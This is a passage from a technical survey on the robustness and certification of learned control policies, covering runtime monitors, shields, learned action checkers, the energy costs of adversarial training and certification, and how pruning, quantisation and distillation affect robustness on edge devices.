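| 2 layers of 8 neurons | 50 s, valid | 4.1 ms |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | 253 s, valid | 8.2 ms |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | no result after 2 hours | 4.0 / 7.8 ms |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | 6 s, invalid | 4.4 / 8.9 ms |

The monitor is fast partly because it can often skip the barrier network, which it examines only if it first finds an unsafe state within reach. For the 16-layer network, it raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A warning means that the barrier conditions failed somewhere the satellite could have gone with its available thrust, not that the satellite was about to leave the safe region.

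These results are promising, but they don't show that the theorem's condition holds, because the theorem requires every check to finish in time and the published times are averages. A satellite most needs a warning near the edge of the safe region, where Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks may take longer because the program has more of the barrier network to examine.

The monitor also needs a reliable model of how the satellite moves, limits on its thrust, and an accurate reading of its state. An attacker who alters the observations could mislead the monitor as well as the policy. The program could guard against this by starting from every state within ε of the observation, but that would enlarge the set it has to check.

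### Doing the slow work before deployment

A shield checks a policy's actions and replaces any that fail. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a way to run the shield less often. Before deployment, a program called ε-ProVe divides the possible inputs to the robot's action-choosing module into a certified region and an uncertified one. In the certified region, the robot carries out the module's action directly. Elsewhere, the shield checks the action first. ε-ProVe's slow analysis happens only once, and the shield rarely runs if the certified region covers most of the states the robot visits.

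The region ε-ProVe certifies may not be completely safe, because its guarantee is probabilistic. In tests by Marzari and colleagues, programs had to map the inputs that led a network to an unsafe action. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while ε-ProVe took 0.65 seconds, found about 90% of the region and had an error of 0.02%. On the hardest of the four tasks, ε-ProVe took 260 seconds. These times are fine for work done before deployment, but the exact method would struggle with anything much larger. Marzari and colleagues also note that shields with safety guarantees have mostly been limited to small problems with discrete states and actions.

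Another option is to change the policy until a proof succeeds. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) does this, so the deployed robot needs neither safety calculations nor a backup controller.

In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026), a learned policy for a small multi-rotor aircraft selects only from a library of controllers that share one safety certificate, so the aircraft stays safe however the policy switches between them. The proof does not depend on how the policy chooses, so the policy can be any size.

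In the same work, a 60 ms delay left an uncertified policy safe in only 2% of simulated flights, while the two policies that used the certified library stayed safe in all of them. The certificate did not cover this delay, so the simulations test the library's safety but do not prove it. The delay is only slightly longer than one period of the illustrative controller, so adding a slow safety check to an uncertified policy could make the policy more dangerous than having no check.

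### Learned action checkers

Some recent robot policies have a second network that scores possible actions before the robot moves. Papers often call this network a verifier, but it only estimates how good each action is and does not prove anything. An altered image could mislead it as well as the policy. Measurements of these systems still show how much delay a check can add.

In *Looking Back to Move Forward*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a small checker called TeV for robot policies that take images and instructions. The policy generates four candidate chunks of actions, and TeV picks the one that best continues the robot's recent movements. TeV can also steer the policy during generation. The robot runs at 15 Hz, so each control period lasts 66.7 ms. The table gives the delay from observation to action and the average task scores out of 100 over 30 trials.

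| Set-up | Delay | Delay in control periods | Bottle into bag | Moving a cup | Pouring water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 94.8 ms | 2 | 60.7 | 79.8 | 40.5 |
| With checking | 118.9 ms | 2 | 67.2 | 87.2 | 69.8 |
| With checking and steering | 159.9 ms | 3 | 69.3 | 88.3 | 68.0 |

Checking added 24 ms, but the robot acted no later than before because the delay rounds up to a whole number of control periods. Scores rose on all three tasks. Steering added another 41 ms, which delayed the robot by a full control period, and changed the scores by about two points in either direction, far less than the variation between trials.

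TeV adds less than 0.15% to the number of weights in the system but 25% to the delay, probably because the policy has to generate four candidates instead of one. Its rankings are also far from certain. In just over 70% of cases, it picked one of the two candidates closest to what a human expert did, compared with 50% for choosing at random.

Larger checkers are much slower. *EVE* (Ali, Patlin and colleagues, 2025) used general vision-language models to correct a robot's actions. One check took 3.59 seconds with an 8-billion-parameter model and 11.59 seconds with a 72-billion-parameter model. These checks would take 72 and 232 control periods in the illustrative controller. Another checker, RoboMonkey, took 1.01 seconds.

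EVE makes up for this by running only when the policy's successive plans disagree with each other. With the largest model, an average simulated task took 333 seconds, compared with 378 for RoboMonkey, which checks every step. EVE raised the average success rate from 67.1% for the policy alone to 72.2%. But a low total time doesn't make each check fast enough for a robot that can't pause for 11 seconds as an arm over a table can, such as a car in traffic. The trigger could also miss an attack that makes the robot follow a consistent but wrong plan.

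### Does certification time hold back deployment?

Some certification methods are clearly too slow to run during operation, but it is harder to find evidence that this is what keeps learned policies out of use.

*DEPLOY-RL* (2026), a study of industrial processes, argues instead that learned policies rarely reach production because developers have no principled way to decide whether one is safe to deploy. Its method makes that decision before deployment, with a conventional controller as the fallback. In simulations of papermaking and a chemical plant, the method wrongly approved 4.4% of cases, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative.

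Some policies also fail the test because they are unsafe, and a faster test would not change that result. *CORE-RL* (2026) runs 10,000 simulated episodes for each combination of policy and conditions. One policy for a simulated car failed in 19.5% of episodes with no added delay or attack, above the permitted 5%.

The looseness of bounds is harder to separate from running time. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) compared ways of computing which states a simple system could reach when controlled by a tiny network with two layers of five neurons. The table shows how much larger each computed region was than the smallest box containing the simulated runs.

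| Method | Running time | Computed region relative to simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| CL-CROWN | 0.023 s | about 650,000 times as large |
| Reach-LP | 0.017 s | about 1,600 times |
| Reach-LP, starting set split into 16 | 0.263 s | 35 times |
| Reach-SDP | 43 s | about 200 times |
| Reach-SDP, starting set split into 16 | 670 s | 13 times |

Only the first two methods would finish within 50 ms, and their regions are so large that they would rarely prove anything useful. Unlike in the CARRL test, more computation time gives tighter bounds here, but the choice of method matters as much. With the starting set split, Reach-LP gave tighter bounds than unsplit Reach-SDP and ran about 160 times faster.

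The lack of a model of the environment is a different kind of obstacle, because more computing time cannot supply one. Everett notes that the model a designer uses usually differs from the real system. Marzari and colleagues call scalability the dominant bottleneck for proofs over many steps, but they also argue that the problem is partly conceptual, since it is unclear whether a guarantee should cover the policy alone, the policy with its environment, or a range of possible environments. Verifying a policy with memory would also require knowing which internal states it can reach.

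Certificates may also cover attacks that have little to do with real dangers. Suppose a Pong policy with 28,224 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, tolerates noise of σ = 0.03. By the earlier table, a unanimous vote over 100 copies certifies an ℓ2 radius of about 0.036. An attacker who spreads this evenly can change each pixel by about a twentieth of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. With 10,000 copies, which take a hundred times as much computation, the change rises to about a seventh of a step, still too small to appear in an ordinary 8-bit image. The attacker could instead change a few pixels by larger amounts within the same radius.

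A bound based on sensor error is more realistic. Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to twice the standard deviation in the sensor's data sheet, which covers about 95% of readings. At 20 readings a second, about one a second would still fall outside that bound.

Regulators have only begun to write rules for AI in aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, started with systems that assist people or work alongside them. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. On the road, openpilot already uses a learned policy, but only to assist a driver, who remains available to take over. We can infer little from either example about what regulators would require of a learned controller with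 no human supervision.

The evidence EASA asks for suggests that speed is a small part of the problem. Developers must show that a system performs its function safely within a declared operational domain, using requirements, robustness testing, performance monitoring and data quality controls. A developer who could certify every decision in a millisecond would have good evidence of robustness to small alterations, but would still have to define where the system may operate and show that the test data represent those conditions.

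## How much energy do adversarial training and certification use?

Few studies of robustness have measured energy use. Adversarial training of a small network appears to use about three times as much energy as ordinary training, according to the best available figures. Nobody seems to have published a measurement for randomized smoothing or for a verifier, so the energy used by certification has to be estimated from running times. By one estimate, certifying an ImageNet photograph could take up to 27.5 kilojoules, enough to run a 10-watt device for 46 minutes.

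### Meters, counters and software estimates

A power meter between the wall socket and the computer gives the most complete measurement, because it includes the fans, the memory and the losses in the power supply. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, notes that a basic meter costs less than €10. He pointed a camera at the display to record the readings.

Many processors also have built-in power sensors. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) tested the sensors in more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and found that power readings were off by about 5%. On the A100 and H100, two data-centre GPUs, the sensor measured power for only 25% of the running time. Readings for one short program ranged from 80 to 200 watts, depending on which moments the sensor measured.

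According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), NVIDIA's sensors update only about ten times a second, which is once every two control periods in the illustrative 50 ms controller. To find the energy of one decision, a developer would have to repeat the same computation many times and divide the total energy by the number of repetitions.

Software estimates need no extra equipment. The simplest multiplies the running time by the processor's rated power. CodeCarbon, a widely used Python library, reads the CPU and GPU sensors and adds an estimate for memory (*Engineering Sustainable Agents*, 2026). Fischer compared both approaches with his meter while 50 image and language models ran on a desktop workstation. CodeCarbon's figures were 20–30% too low, and the rated-power estimates ranged from 40% too low to 40% too high. An earlier comparison, *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning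 models?* (2023), found that CodeCarbon's figures ranged from 20% too low to 2% too high, so the error varies between machines.

Energy figures for small devices also depend on whether they include idle power. *Jetson-ORB-SLAM3* (2026) reports that a Jetson Orin Nano, a small robot computer, drew 6.3 watts while tracking a camera's position and 4.7 watts while idle. Counting the whole board's power gives almost four times as much energy as counting only the extra 1.6 watts. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) subtracts idle power, which is useful for comparing programs, but a robot's battery has to supply the idle power too.

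### Does a larger perturbation bound use more energy?

Hasan, Shahid and Imteaj (2024), in *Towards Sustainable SecureML*, call their work the first study of the carbon footprint of adversarial machine learning. They trained a small network on MNIST on a rented computer with no GPU and tracked its energy use with CodeCarbon. They report that energy use rises about tenfold as the perturbation size ε increases, and conclude that training on larger perturbations takes more energy.

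A larger ε probably doesn't make adversarial training use more energy. In FGSM, ε only scales the step, and multiplying by 0.5 takes no more arithmetic than multiplying by 0.1. The same is true of PGD with a fixed number of rounds.

The reported times suggest a different explanation. The table lists the durations of the FGSM experiments, with the increase from the previous row in brackets.

| ε | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
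|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.6 s | 36.7 s |
| 0.2 | 42.0 s (+16.4) | 59.4 s (+22.7) |
| 0.3 | 58.3 s (+16.3) | 84.2 s (+24.9) |
| 0.4 | 75.0 s (+16.7) | 110.5 s (+26.3) |
| 0.5 | 91.7 s (+16.7) | 133.2 s (+22.7) |

These look like readings from a timer that wasn't reset between experiments. If so, the ordinary network took about 16.5 seconds at every value of ε. Either way, the ordinary network never trains on adversarial examples, so its rising times can't mean that its training required more computation.

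The timings appear to be cumulative, but this is still an inference from the numbers. For its code, the paper cites a notebook in the repository of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the general library the team used, rather than a repository of the team's own.

The energy figures add little information beyond the durations. In almost every row, the CPU energy equals the duration multiplied by 42.5 watts, so CodeCarbon probably assumed a constant power draw instead of reading a sensor. Several of the energy totals are also smaller than the CPU energy they should include.

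The same team's follow-up, *Evaluating Sustainability and Social Costs of Adversarial Training in Machine Learning*, provides more direct evidence against the claim that a larger ε requires more computation, although Hasan and colleagues repeat the claim there. Ordinary training on MNIST used 0.0055 kilowatt-hours (one kilowatt-hour is 3,600 kilojoules). Adversarial training with FGSM used between 0.0177 and 0.0182 kilowatt-hours at every ε from 0.01 to 0.9, with no upward trend.

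Adversarial training used about 3.2 times the energy of ordinary training, while counting forward and backward passes for a single-step attack gives an estimate of 1.67 times. Some of the gap may come from also training on unaltered images, or from software overheads. The choice of ε affected robustness but not training energy. Under an FGSM attack with ε = 0.49, the network trained at ε = 0.01 was 31% accurate and the one trained at ε = 0.5 was 90% accurate.

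### The robustness-carbon index

In the first study, Hasan and colleagues also proposed an index of how much carbon a gain in robustness costs:

index = | relative change in emissions / relative change in accuracy under attack |

At ε = 0.2 with FGSM, accuracy under attack rose from 30.31% for the ordinary network to 91.74% for the robust one, a relative increase of 203%. Emissions were 41% higher, so the index is 0.20. Lower values are meant to be better.

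The index is misleading when the ordinary network's accuracy is very low, because even a small improvement is then a large relative gain. At ε = 0.3, the robust network kept 86.88% accuracy and the index was 0.019. At ε = 0.4, the robust network's accuracy was only 40.16%, but the index improved to 0.005 because the ordinary network's accuracy had fallen to 0.46%.

The ordinary network's accuracy was zero under PGD at ε = 0.4, so calculating the relative gain requires dividing by zero. Hasan and colleagues list the index as infinite and interpret this as a tipping point where robustness becomes environmentally unsustainable. Dividing the extra energy by the gain in percentage points would avoid the zero denominator here.

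### Energy for larger training runs

Energy measurements on MNIST are a poor guide to how much energy large-scale robust training uses. The largest CIFAR-10 runs by Debenedetti and colleagues took more than 16 days on four V100 GPUs. If each GPU drew 250 watts, one run used about 384 kilowatt-hours, about 21,000 times as much as adversarial training on MNIST. Generating that electricity would emit about 146 kg of carbon dioxide at 0.38 kg per kilowatt-hour, the figure Fischer uses for Germany.

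A research project usually needs many runs. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which used PGD during training to study privacy, estimates total emissions of roughly 1,200 kg. That figure covers all of the project's GPU use and comes from an online calculator based on rated power, so it can't be converted into emissions per robust model.

### Estimating the energy of a certificate

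The figure of 27.5 kilojoules comes from multiplying the 110 seconds that Cohen and colleagues needed for one ImageNet photograph by 250 watts, the approximate rated power of their GPU. The GPU may have used less energy than this if it did not run at full power throughout. The figure also excludes the energy used by the rest of the computer, which a wall meter would include.

A 10-watt device would not necessarily take 46 minutes to compute the certificate, because small devices and large GPUs use different amounts of energy per forward pass. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* gives smoothing times on several devices but no power measurements. The table combines some of those times with assumed power draws. Every row is for 100,000 noisy copies of one image.

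| Image and network | Device | Time | Assumed power | Estimated energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | RTX 2080 Ti | 110 s | 250 W | 27.5 kJ |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | A100 | 9.8 s | 400 W | 3.9 kJ |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | Jetson Orin Nano | 91.8 s | 10 W | 0.9 kJ |
| CIFAR-10, SqueezeNet | Jetson Orin Nano | 33.3 s | 10 W | 0.3 kJ |
| CIFAR-10, SqueezeNet | Raspberry Pi 4 | 690.9 s | 2.52 W (idle only) | at least 1.7 kJ |

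The Jetson takes nine times as long as the A100 for the same network but may use only a quarter of the energy. The comparison is uncertain because a small network probably doesn't keep an A100 at full power. The Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, is slow and wasteful here. Even at the idle power that *CucumberVision at the Edge* measured, it would use about five times the Jetson's estimated total energy over the run.

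The same smoothing paper proposes a faster method, which makes one forward pass and approximates the effect of the noise mathematically. This cut the Jetson's time for ResNet-110 from 91.8 seconds to 2.8, which at 10 watts would save 97% of the energy. However, on CIFAR-10, with a network trained without noise, a real vote at σ = 0.5 certified the correct class for only 8.4% of images, even at a radius of zero, while the approximation certified 85.4%. Most of the approximation's certificates in this test therefore appear to be wrong about how the real vote would go.

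A verifier's energy use is harder to predict because its running time varies widely. On the 36 ACAS Xu problems described earlier, ACT's median time was 2 seconds and its longest was 99 seconds. A computer drawing 250 watts would use 0.5 kilojoules for the median problem and 25 kilojoules for the slowest. At the same assumed power, α,β-CROWN would have used 208 kilowatt-hours during the 832 hours it spent on tasks that timed out.

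### A defence that saved energy on a neuromorphic chip

Defences do not always increase energy use. In *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics*, Kaczmarek (March 2026) reported a defence that made attacks much less successful while slightly reducing the energy per inference. He tested it on the Akida AKD1000, a neuromorphic chip whose artificial neurons communicate through brief pulses called spikes. The chip does most of its work only when a spike arrives.

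The network looked for faults in sensor data from a simulated lunar rover. An attack succeeded if it made the network classify a fault as normal operation. One attack used ten rounds of PGD, and the other, called jitter, randomly shifted the timing of the input spikes. Kaczmarek added three layers of defence one at a time:

| Defence | PGD success | Jitter success | Energy per inference | Spike activity |
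|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 75.8% | 48.2 µJ | 1.00 |
| Input encoding | 45.9% | 35.0% | 51.4 µJ | 1.08 |
| Plus adaptive thresholds | 32.1% | 30.2% | 49.8 µJ | 1.02 |
| Plus limits on learning | 18.7% | 25.1% | 45.1 µJ | 0.94 |

The first layer represents each input as a mixture of possible spike patterns, so a small shift in timing matters less, but it produces more spikes and uses more energy. The second makes a neuron temporarily harder to trigger after it fires, which suppresses sudden bursts. This network keeps learning while it runs, so the third layer limits learning at connections whose weights have been fluctuating. With all three, the network produced 6% fewer spikes than the undefended one and used about 6% less energy.

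A GPU would probably not save energy this way, because it would do the same matrix calculations whether or not a neuron was active. The defence also only lowers the success rate of two particular attacks, and is neither ordinary adversarial training nor a certificate. A stronger attack might do better. With a larger PGD perturbation (0.15 instead of 0.1), the success rate against the full defence rose to 35.4%.

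The energy figure seems to leave out some of the defence's work, because an ordinary computer connected to the chip encoded the inputs, while the power sensors were on the chip's own board. When Kaczmarek added the encoding, processing outside the chip took 0.08 ms longer. An extra 0.04 watts over that time would cancel the full defence's saving of only 3.1 microjoules. He reports no extra outside time for the full defence, although it includes the same encoding. The result is encouraging, but confirming it requires measuring the whole system's energy use, and Kaczmarek notes that it may not carry over to closed-loop control.

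### Energy spent once and energy spent at every decision

Suppose that preparing a policy takes energy E₀ and each decision takes energy e. After n decisions, the total is

E₀ + n × e

The recurring energy use, ne, exceeds the preparation energy, E₀, once n is greater than E₀/e. Adversarial training mainly increases E₀, although a larger network also raises e and a compressed one lowers it.

PGD training on CIFAR-10 took 117 minutes in the April 2026 benchmark, and certifying one CIFAR-10 image by smoothing with 100,000 copies took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds. If both computations drew the same power, about 470 certificates would use as much energy as the training run. A controller making 20 decisions a second would need that many certificates in 23 seconds to certify every decision, but computing them would take about two hours.

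Certification takes much longer to use as much energy as training when the certificate needs less computation and the training run is very large. Suppose the illustrative controller runs on a 10-watt device and spends the whole control period on 1,000 noisy copies, using 0.5 joules per decision. One robot would have to run continuously for 4.4 years to use the 384 kilowatt-hours estimated for the large CIFAR-10 training run, but a fleet of 1,000 would use that much in 38 hours.

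The break-even point also changes if preparation and operation use different hardware. RRISE breaks even with smoothing at the full sample size after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs, assuming every pass uses the same energy. If a pass on the server used four times as much energy as one on the robot, as the A100 and Jetson estimates suggest, RRISE would break even after 200,000 to 400,000 inputs.

For a battery-powered robot, the energy per decision can matter even when training uses most of the total energy, because training runs on mains electricity. A 100 watt-hour battery could power a 10-watt computer for ten hours, not counting the motors. At the Jetson's idle power of 4.7 watts, the battery would last about 21 hours, so even a certificate that used no energy could add at most about 11 hours.

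## Do pruning, quantisation and smaller architectures keep a model robust on edge devices?

A small network suits a battery-powered device, but robustness tends to need a large one. *Adversarial Pruning* (2024), a survey and benchmark, explains that an ordinary network only has to separate the training images by class, while a robust one has to keep the whole region around each image on the correct side of the boundary. This requires a more complicated boundary, which is harder to form with fewer weights.

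Pruning, quantisation and distillation (training a small network to imitate a large one) are meant to reduce the memory, time or energy that a forward pass needs. They usually add training time, because a compressed network needs further training to recover and distillation requires training the large network first. In most of the results below, moderate compression lowers accuracy under attack by one to three percentage points. The savings are harder to predict, and some compressed networks run more slowly than the originals.

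### Letting the attack decide which weights to remove

The usual way to prune a network is to delete the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the adversarial loss to decide which weights to delete. It starts with an adversarially trained network and gives every weight an importance score, initially proportional to the weight. It then freezes the weights and trains only the scores on adversarial examples. Each forward pass uses only the weights with the highest scores, say the top 10%, but the backward pass updates every score, so a weight that has dropped out can return. After 20 epochs, *HYDRA* deletes the low-scoring weights and trains the rest on adversarial examples.

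The table shows the accuracy of VGG-16, an image network, on CIFAR-10 under a 50-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255. Without pruning, its accuracy was 51.9%.

| Weights removed | HYDRA | Smallest weights removed | Compact network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49.5% | 47.7% | 45.6% |
| 95% | 48.7% | 45.2% | 42.3% |
| 99% | 41.7% | 34.1% | 24.6% |

Training a large network and then pruning it worked much better than training a compact one, but it takes longer. HYDRA trained for 100 epochs before pruning, 20 to learn the scores that decide which weights to remove, and 100 afterwards, more than twice as many as for an unpruned network. Pruning also lost more robust accuracy on a harder task. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, removing 95% of a ResNet-50's weights cut its robust accuracy from 32.0% to 21.4%.

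Pruning can make a network more robust. Sehwag and colleagues took an ordinary VGG-16 with 0% accuracy under attack and searched for the half of its weights that would be most accurate under attack. Keeping only those weights, without changing their values, raised that accuracy to 43.5%.

Many pruning papers tested robustness too weakly for their results to be compared. Of the 26 methods covered in *Adversarial Pruning*, only nine had been tested with AutoAttack, and three papers used PGD with fewer than ten steps. *Adversarial Pruning* retrained the methods that had working code and tested them all with AutoAttack. HYDRA's VGG-16 with 90% of its weights removed scored 43.8%, lower than originally reported, partly because the attack was stronger and partly because the original model had used extra training data.

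HARP, which can remove a different share of weights from each layer, did best at extreme pruning. Its ResNet-18 scored 45.4% with 90% of the weights removed and 45.5% with 99% removed. With another method, PwoA, the score fell from 45.4% to 29.0% over the same range.

### Why fewer weights need not mean less time

Unstructured pruning, which HYDRA uses, sets individual weights to zero regardless of their position. The layers keep their original shape, and most processors take as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Without special software or hardware for sparse networks, a network with 99% of its weights removed may run no faster.

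Pruning also reduces memory by less than it reduces the number of weights. *Adversarial Robustness of Distilled and Pruned Deep Learning-based Wireless Classifiers* (Baishya and Manoj, 2024) removes 96.5% of the 2.7 million weights in one layer of a network that identifies radio signals. At 32 bits a weight, the full layer takes 10.8 MB. A simple sparse format must also store the position of each remaining weight. If each position takes another 32 bits, the pruned layer takes about 0.76 MB, so it has 29 times fewer weights but is only 14 times smaller. With half of the weights removed, this format would save no memory.

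Structured pruning removes whole filters, the groups of weights that each produce one output channel. The next layer then needs fewer inputs, so the network becomes smaller and any processor can run it. But it loses more robustness than unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights. When Sehwag and colleagues removed half of the filters in VGG-16, its accuracy under attack fell from 51% to 38.0%, lower than when they removed 99% of the individual weights. *Adversarial Pruning* also found that unstructured pruning kept more accuracy and robustness at 90% sparsity, with one exception on CIFAR-10.

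Even structured pruning may save little time. *ORBITAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) pruned EEGNet, a small network that identifies imagined movements from brain signals. The smallest version run on the Jetson Orin Nano did half the arithmetic of the original, but its time per inference fell by only 8%, from 0.171 to 0.158 ms, and its energy use fell by 16%. In a network this small, fixed overheads probably take up most of the time, as they did when small networks were trained on powerful GPUs.

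### How rounding can hide a weakness

Quantisation rounds each number in a network to one of a small set of evenly spaced levels. With 8 bits there are 256 levels. If the weights range from −1 to 1, the levels are about 0.008 apart, and a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.298. With 2 bits there are only four levels, 0.67 apart, and the same weight may become zero. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory for weights to a quarter.

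Post-training quantisation rounds the numbers in a finished network, sometimes using a few sample inputs to choose the range. Quantisation-aware training simulates the rounding in every forward pass, so the network can adapt to it. *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers*, a 2025 survey, notes that this makes training slower. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere, which would stop training. The usual solution, the straight-through estimator, ignores the rounding during the backward pass.

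An attacker has the same problem. If the network rounds its activations (the values passed between layers), the exact gradient at the input may be zero. FGSM, which follows the gradient, then leaves the image unchanged, so accuracy under FGSM equals ordinary accuracy. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) calls this a false sense of security because other attacks still work.

*Defensive Quantization* (2019) tested adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks with 2-bit quantisation, and one of them looked more robust than it was. That network, which passed its activations through a tanh function, kept 71.0% accuracy under a white-box attack, in which the attacker can see the weights and compute gradients, but only 61.6% under a black-box attack, in which the attacker lacks that access. The better-informed attacker should do at least as well, so the white-box attack must have been failing for a technical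 reason. With a different activation function, the white-box attack was the stronger one, as expected, leaving 48.9% accuracy compared with 59.4% under the black-box attack.

Several tests can expose this problem:

- Construct adversarial examples on a full-precision copy of the network and try them on the quantised one.
- Run an attack that needs only the network's outputs and no gradients.
- Use the straight-through estimator, so that the attack gets a usable gradient.
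- Increase the number of attack steps and check that the result has settled.

*Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) tested quantised networks with gradient-free attacks. When both weights and activations were quantised, successful examples from one of these attacks changed the input much less than those from a gradient attack. Quantising only the weights gave no apparent gain in robustness, which fits the explanation that rounding the activations blocks the gradient.

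Quantising a network to 8 bits can have a negligible effect on its robustness. *AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) attacked EEGNet with 20-step PGD, using straight-through gradients for the quantised versions. Accuracy under attack was 22.8% at full precision, 22.6% with post-training quantisation and 22.5% with quantisation-aware training. Attacks transferred from the full-precision network gave almost the same results, so rounding was not weakening the direct attacks by obscuring the gradients. These networks had no adversarial training, so the experiment shows that 8-bit rounding did not make them robust, but not how much robustness a well-defended network would keep.

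The same study shows why robust accuracy can mislead on its own. With 70% of its weights removed, EEGNet scored 24.0% under attack, more than the original network. But its accuracy without an attack had fallen to 26.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four classes, so an attack could hardly lower it.

Other evidence on quantisation is mixed. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) describes a study by Costa and colleagues in which 8-bit networks on edge hardware resisted some attacks better than full-precision networks. It notes, however, that the study only reused existing attacks and did not look for hardware-specific weaknesses. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) found that adversarially trained networks were vulnerable to the errors that quantisation introduces. But Sehwag and colleagues found that quantising to 8 bits reduced robust accuracy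 by less than half a percentage point, even in networks that had already had 99% of their weights pruned.

### Learning from a robust teacher

In distillation, a small student network learns from the outputs of a larger teacher. A photograph may be labelled only "cat", but the teacher might give "cat" 70%, "dog" 25% and "truck" almost nothing, so the student also learns which classes are easy to confuse. Melis and colleagues describe an extension, robust distillation, which attacks the student's input and trains the student to match a robust teacher's output despite the attack.

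The student takes less compute to run than the teacher, but training it still requires an attack on every image. By the count used earlier, a training step with ten rounds of PGD takes 23 units, where a unit is one forward pass through the student. If the teacher takes 20 times as much compute to run, a single forward pass through it adds 20 units, bringing the total to 43. Training the teacher also takes compute, and *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026) identifies this as the main use of compute in distillation in general.

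A more robust teacher does not always produce a more robust student. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) trained ResNet-18 students with many different robust teachers and six distillation methods. Training the same network directly with TRADES gave 46.46% accuracy under AutoAttack. Depending on the teacher, the students' average accuracy ranged from more than three percentage points below this to more than three points above it. A developer could therefore spend compute on a large teacher and end up with a less robust network than direct training would have produced.

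One possible reason is that the adversarial examples come from attacks on the student. *CIARD* (2025) found that these examples increasingly fooled the teacher as well as training went on, so the teacher's answers became less reliable. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) reports that a method called IAD reduces this problem by using the student's predictions to limit how far it follows the teacher. Even with *CARD* (2026), one of the newest methods, the student is less robust overall than its teacher.

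Baishya and Manoj report that distilled and pruned networks were more robust than a standard one, with gains of about 20 percentage points under strong PGD attacks. But the distilled student has the same architecture and number of weights (2.83 million) as the standard network, so comparing them tests the training method at a fixed size. The pruned network is better evidence that a compressed network can be robust, since it kept most of the gain with far fewer weights.

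### Small architectures

Different edge devices need networks of different sizes, and distillation normally has to start again for each size. *ProARD* (2025) trains one large network containing many smaller ones that share its weights. It trains the largest with TRADES, then distils it into the others. When the smaller networks were picked at random during training, most were much less accurate and robust than a separately trained ResNet-50. A progressive training scheme produced accurate, robust networks across a range of sizes, so a developer can choose one to fit the device without training again.

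The choice of architecture can matter more than compression. In the radar study described below, an uncompressed 1 MB network was 83.8% accurate under attack, while the 228 MB AlexNet, an older design, scored 75.4%. Even after compression to 12.5 MB, AlexNet was much larger and less robust than the small network. Among the brain-signal networks, ShallowConvNet scored 42.4% under PGD and EEGNet only 22.8%, although their ordinary accuracy was almost identical. Neither the small radar network nor ShallowConvNet was designed for robustness, so a developer should probably compare several small architectures under attack before compressing a large one.

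### Adversarial fine-tuning after compression

Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, tried to reduce training time as well as inference time. They trained an ordinary network, compressed it, and then trained it on adversarial examples for three epochs instead of 20. The table shows accuracy under attack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after structured pruning or 8-bit quantisation.

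| Network before fine-tuning | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, pruned | 0.0% | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Ordinary, quantised | 0.1% | 0.0% | 60.0% |
| Adversarially trained, pruned | 35.3% | 3.3% | 57.1% |
| Adversarially trained, quantised | 58.1% | 4.0% | 57.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning, a routine step after compression, removed almost all of the adversarially trained networks' robustness. It also raised their accuracy on unaltered images, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would think the networks had improved.

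The scores in the last column look too high. They are slightly higher than the best result under 50-step PGD in the April 2026 benchmark, where networks trained for 100 epochs, so the attack used here was probably weaker.

When Thorsteinsson and colleagues used AutoAttack on larger networks, the results were much lower. A quantised WideResNet with three epochs of adversarial fine-tuning scored 20.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 20.0% for an uncompressed one after full adversarial training. Their conclusion that fine-tuning can match full training relies on a very weak baseline, since a smaller ResNet-18 reached 50.5% in the April 2026 benchmark.

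The time saving is more convincing. On CIFAR-10, full adversarial training took about 118 minutes, fine-tuning an uncompressed network about 14, and fine-tuning a compressed one about 10. Most of the saving comes from running fewer epochs. Judging by the number of passes in a 20-step attack, the ordinary training before fine-tuning would add roughly eight minutes, so the whole process would still be about six times as fast as full adversarial training.

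### Robust radar classifiers on an FPGA

In the most detailed hardware study, *ARMOR* (March 2026), Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues built classifiers that identify vehicles and ships in radar images, which a small satellite might have to process on board. They ran the classifiers on FPGAs, chips whose circuits a developer can reconfigure to suit a particular network.

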